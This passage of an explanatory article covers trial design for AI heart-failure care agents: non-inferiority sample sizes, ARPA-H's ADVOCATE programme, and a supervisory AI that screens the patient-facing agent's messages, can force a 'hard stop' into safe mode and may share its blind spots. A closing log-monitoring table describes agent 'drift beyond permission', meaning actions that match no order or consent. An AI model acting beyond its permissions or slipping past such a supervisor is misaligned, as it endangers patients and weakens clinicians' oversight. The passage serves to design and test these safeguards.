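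A micro-randomised trial is an efficient way to find out which messages help, but it can't test the change of role. *Designing digital health interventions with causal inference and multi-armed bandits* notes that micro-randomised trials measure short-term responses, while ordinary trials measure later results, such as readmission. Joan would also know that a reminder might come on any morning, so she might wait for it instead of learning to manage without it. And if the agent chose at random each day between directing her and planning with her, she would experience the switching back and forth that the clinic wants to avoid.

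### How many patients the trial needs

The main question in step 3 is whether stepping back leads to more readmissions and deaths. A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't answer this, because small trials often miss real differences. The clinic needs a non-inferiority trial, in which researchers decide in advance how much worse a result they would tolerate and then try to rule out anything worse than that.

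Suppose 20% of patients in both groups have an unplanned readmission or die within 90 days, and the margin is 5 percentage points. Let *p* be the event rate and *d* the margin. The number of patients needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

If stepping back is worse by the full margin, the 1.96 limits the chance of declaring it acceptable to 2.5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of showing that stepping back is acceptable if the two roles are equally safe. With unrounded values, the squared term is about 7.85, so *n* = 7.85 × 0.32 ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,005 patients per group.

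With that many patients and equal results in both groups, the 95% confidence interval would extend 3.5 points either way, which is inside the margin. Results in the trial could be about 1.4 points worse with stepping back and still pass.

The margin is the most debatable number in the calculation. A margin of five percentage points means accepting up to five more patients in every hundred who die or return to hospital, an increase of a quarter. Some cardiologists would refuse to accept that, but a smaller margin would require a much larger trial.

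| Event rate | Margin | Patients per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 252 |
| 20% | 5 points | 1,005 |
| 20% | 3 points | 2,791 |
| 10% | 5 points | 566 |
| 10% | 2.5 points | 2,261 |

The lower event rate may be more realistic, because the trial randomises only patients who have become stable. At that rate, a five-percentage-point margin would allow events to increase by half, so the smaller trial would be a weaker test of safety.

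To justify the change, the trial must rule out extra harm and also show that patients gain something. *Study protocol for a pragmatic randomised controlled trial in Belgian primary care* shows how to test two claims in a fixed order without correcting for multiple testing, by testing the second only if the first succeeds. Here, the researchers would test harm first and unaided performance second. If 50% of the patients kept under direction could manage without prompts, about 385 patients per group would be enough to detect an increase to 60%. The harm test needs more patients than that, so it determines the size of the trial.

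Existing studies of health agents are far smaller. The insulin trial had 32 patients, CHAT-AF had 103 and the Hong Kong chatbot trial had 627. ManageHF, which tested an app after a heart failure admission, aimed for 500 patients, but recruitment suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic and the trial stopped early with 62, of whom 43 completed it. One comparison was between groups of 30 and 32. If 20% of each group had been readmitted, the confidence interval for the difference would have extended about 20 percentage points either way, so the researchers could not have ruled out a doubling of readmissions.

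The full sequence requires more patients than the 2,010 in step 3. If 60% of the patients using the agent became ready, 3,350 patients would have to start with it, and the usual-care group would bring the total to 5,025. Health systems could leave out the usual-care group if another trial had already shown that the agent was useful, but they would still have to pool their patients.

### ADVOCATE's supervision and trials

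ADVOCATE, the public programme for heart failure agents, is the most likely source of numbers like these. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Innovative Solutions Opening*, which set out the programme for bidders, describes a similar sequence to the one above. Evaluators test prototypes on simulated patients from month 9. From month 21, they have real people use improved versions and compare the agents with cardiologists. Health systems run randomised trials in the last 15 months.

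To advance, an agent must keep its serious error rate below 5% in the first evaluation and below 3% in the second. It must also make appropriate decisions about urgency in more than 85% of cases in the first and more than 95% in the second. These thresholds are for choosing among developers and would be far too loose for daily use. If a 3% error rate applied to each daily exchange, 94% of patients would experience at least one serious error in 90 days.

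The programme therefore includes a supervisory agent, a separate AI system that checks both what the patient-facing agent outputs and what patients tell that agent. It estimates the risk of acting and of not acting, and decides whether a message can go out or needs a clinician's review. If the patient-facing agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor can trigger a "hard stop" and put it in a safe mode. ARPA-H chose Stanford University to build the supervisor, which runs three stages of checks, from least to most resource-intensive. A filter looks for outliers, then a set of rules screens the output, and finally an auditing agent investigates and gives reasons for each claim.

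If Joan's agent drafted "You could take a second tablet today," the filter might flag it as unlike her usual messages, and the rules should then block it because no order allows a second tablet. The auditor would be more useful for a draft like "That sounds quite normal," which breaks no dosing rule but could be dangerous if she had just mentioned sleeping on three pillows.

Developers train the supervisor separately from the agents it checks, partly so that it doesn't just agree with them. But two systems built on similar language models may still make the same mistakes, so the trials need to measure how often both fail together. The health systems also need to define safe mode for each role. If safe mode only turned the agent off, a patient in her first week would lose the instructions she depends on, so at that stage it should switch to a fixed schedule and a call from the nurse.

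The supervisor could also miss the slower kind of failure. "Please weigh yourself now" is a correct message on both day 3 and day 180, so a supervisor that judged each message separately would approve it every time. The supervisor therefore needs data on the patient's history and how long she has been in her current role.

ARPA-H hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as its independent evaluator. The laboratory's work includes testing unusual cases, and developers can use its data in their applications to the FDA. According to ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, organisations that bid to run the patient trials can't also bid to build the agents or the supervisor. Their clinicians may still advise the developers as independent consultants, so the separation isn't complete. On the same page, ARPA-H tells developers that "more automation is preferred",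 which makes independent testing more important.

Two groups will run the trials. The Duke Clinical Research Institute leads a consortium that includes five large health systems and rural clinics, and will test both the agents and their supervisors. Kaiser Permanente will start with existing records, then introduce agents under cardiologists' oversight, and finally run a pilot and a randomised trial with about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres in Northern California. Half the patients and their physicians will have an agent's help with treatment decisions, and the other half will receive routine care.

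This would be a large trial by the standards of the field, but it compares having the agent with not having it, rather than one role with the other. If Kaiser randomised patients in the agent group again when they became ready for the change of role, and 60% became ready, each role would have 375 patients. With a 20% event rate, that would be enough to rule out an increase of about 8 percentage points, but not 5.

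ARPA-H's solicitation lists hospital admissions, emergency visits, cardiovascular deaths, serious adverse events, clinicians' time and adherence to treatment as outcomes. It also requires agents to adapt to patients' preferences in more than 95% of interactions by the second evaluation. None of these measures would show whether patients could manage without the agent, so an agent that never reduced its role could pass. Adding two weeks without prompts at the end of each trial would cost little and would provide that evidence.

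### Signs of failure in the logs

After launch, the clinic has to look for failures in its own records. The thresholds below are starting points that no study has validated.

| Failure | How it shows in the logs | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck in direction | Daily prompts continue in month three although the patient is stable; nobody has offered her a test without them | The nurse reviews the case within a week and offers the test; if the patient prefers her reminders, the nurse records that choice |
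| Early withdrawal | Missed weights increase within two weeks of a step back, or the patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Ask about symptoms first, then restore the reminders the same day; if several patients are affected, pause all further step-backs |
| Flip-flopping | More than two changes of role in a month without a change in symptoms, weight or treatment | Keep the firmer role until the nurse has reviewed the case; widen the gap between the rules for stepping back and stepping in |
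| Drift beyond permission | An instruction or action matches no current order, protocol or consent | Block that kind of action at once; tell the clinician and patient; check other patients' logs and repeat the original tests before restoring it |

To find agents stuck in the directing role, the clinic can count each month how many patients have an agent in each role and how long it has been in that role. If nearly everyone who went home in the spring still receives a morning task list in the autumn, the agent isn't moving to collaboration, however well each patient seems to be doing.

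It is harder to confirm that the agent stepped back too early, because some patients will return to hospital whatever it does. If 20% of patients return within 90 days, at an even rate, a clinic whose agent steps back from 50 patients should expect about three returns in the next 30 days. Eight or more would happen by chance in only about one in 50 groups of that size, so the clinic should stop reducing the agent's role and investigate. Five would look like bad luck at one clinic, but five at each of 20 clinics would be alarming, so clinics need to pool their counts.
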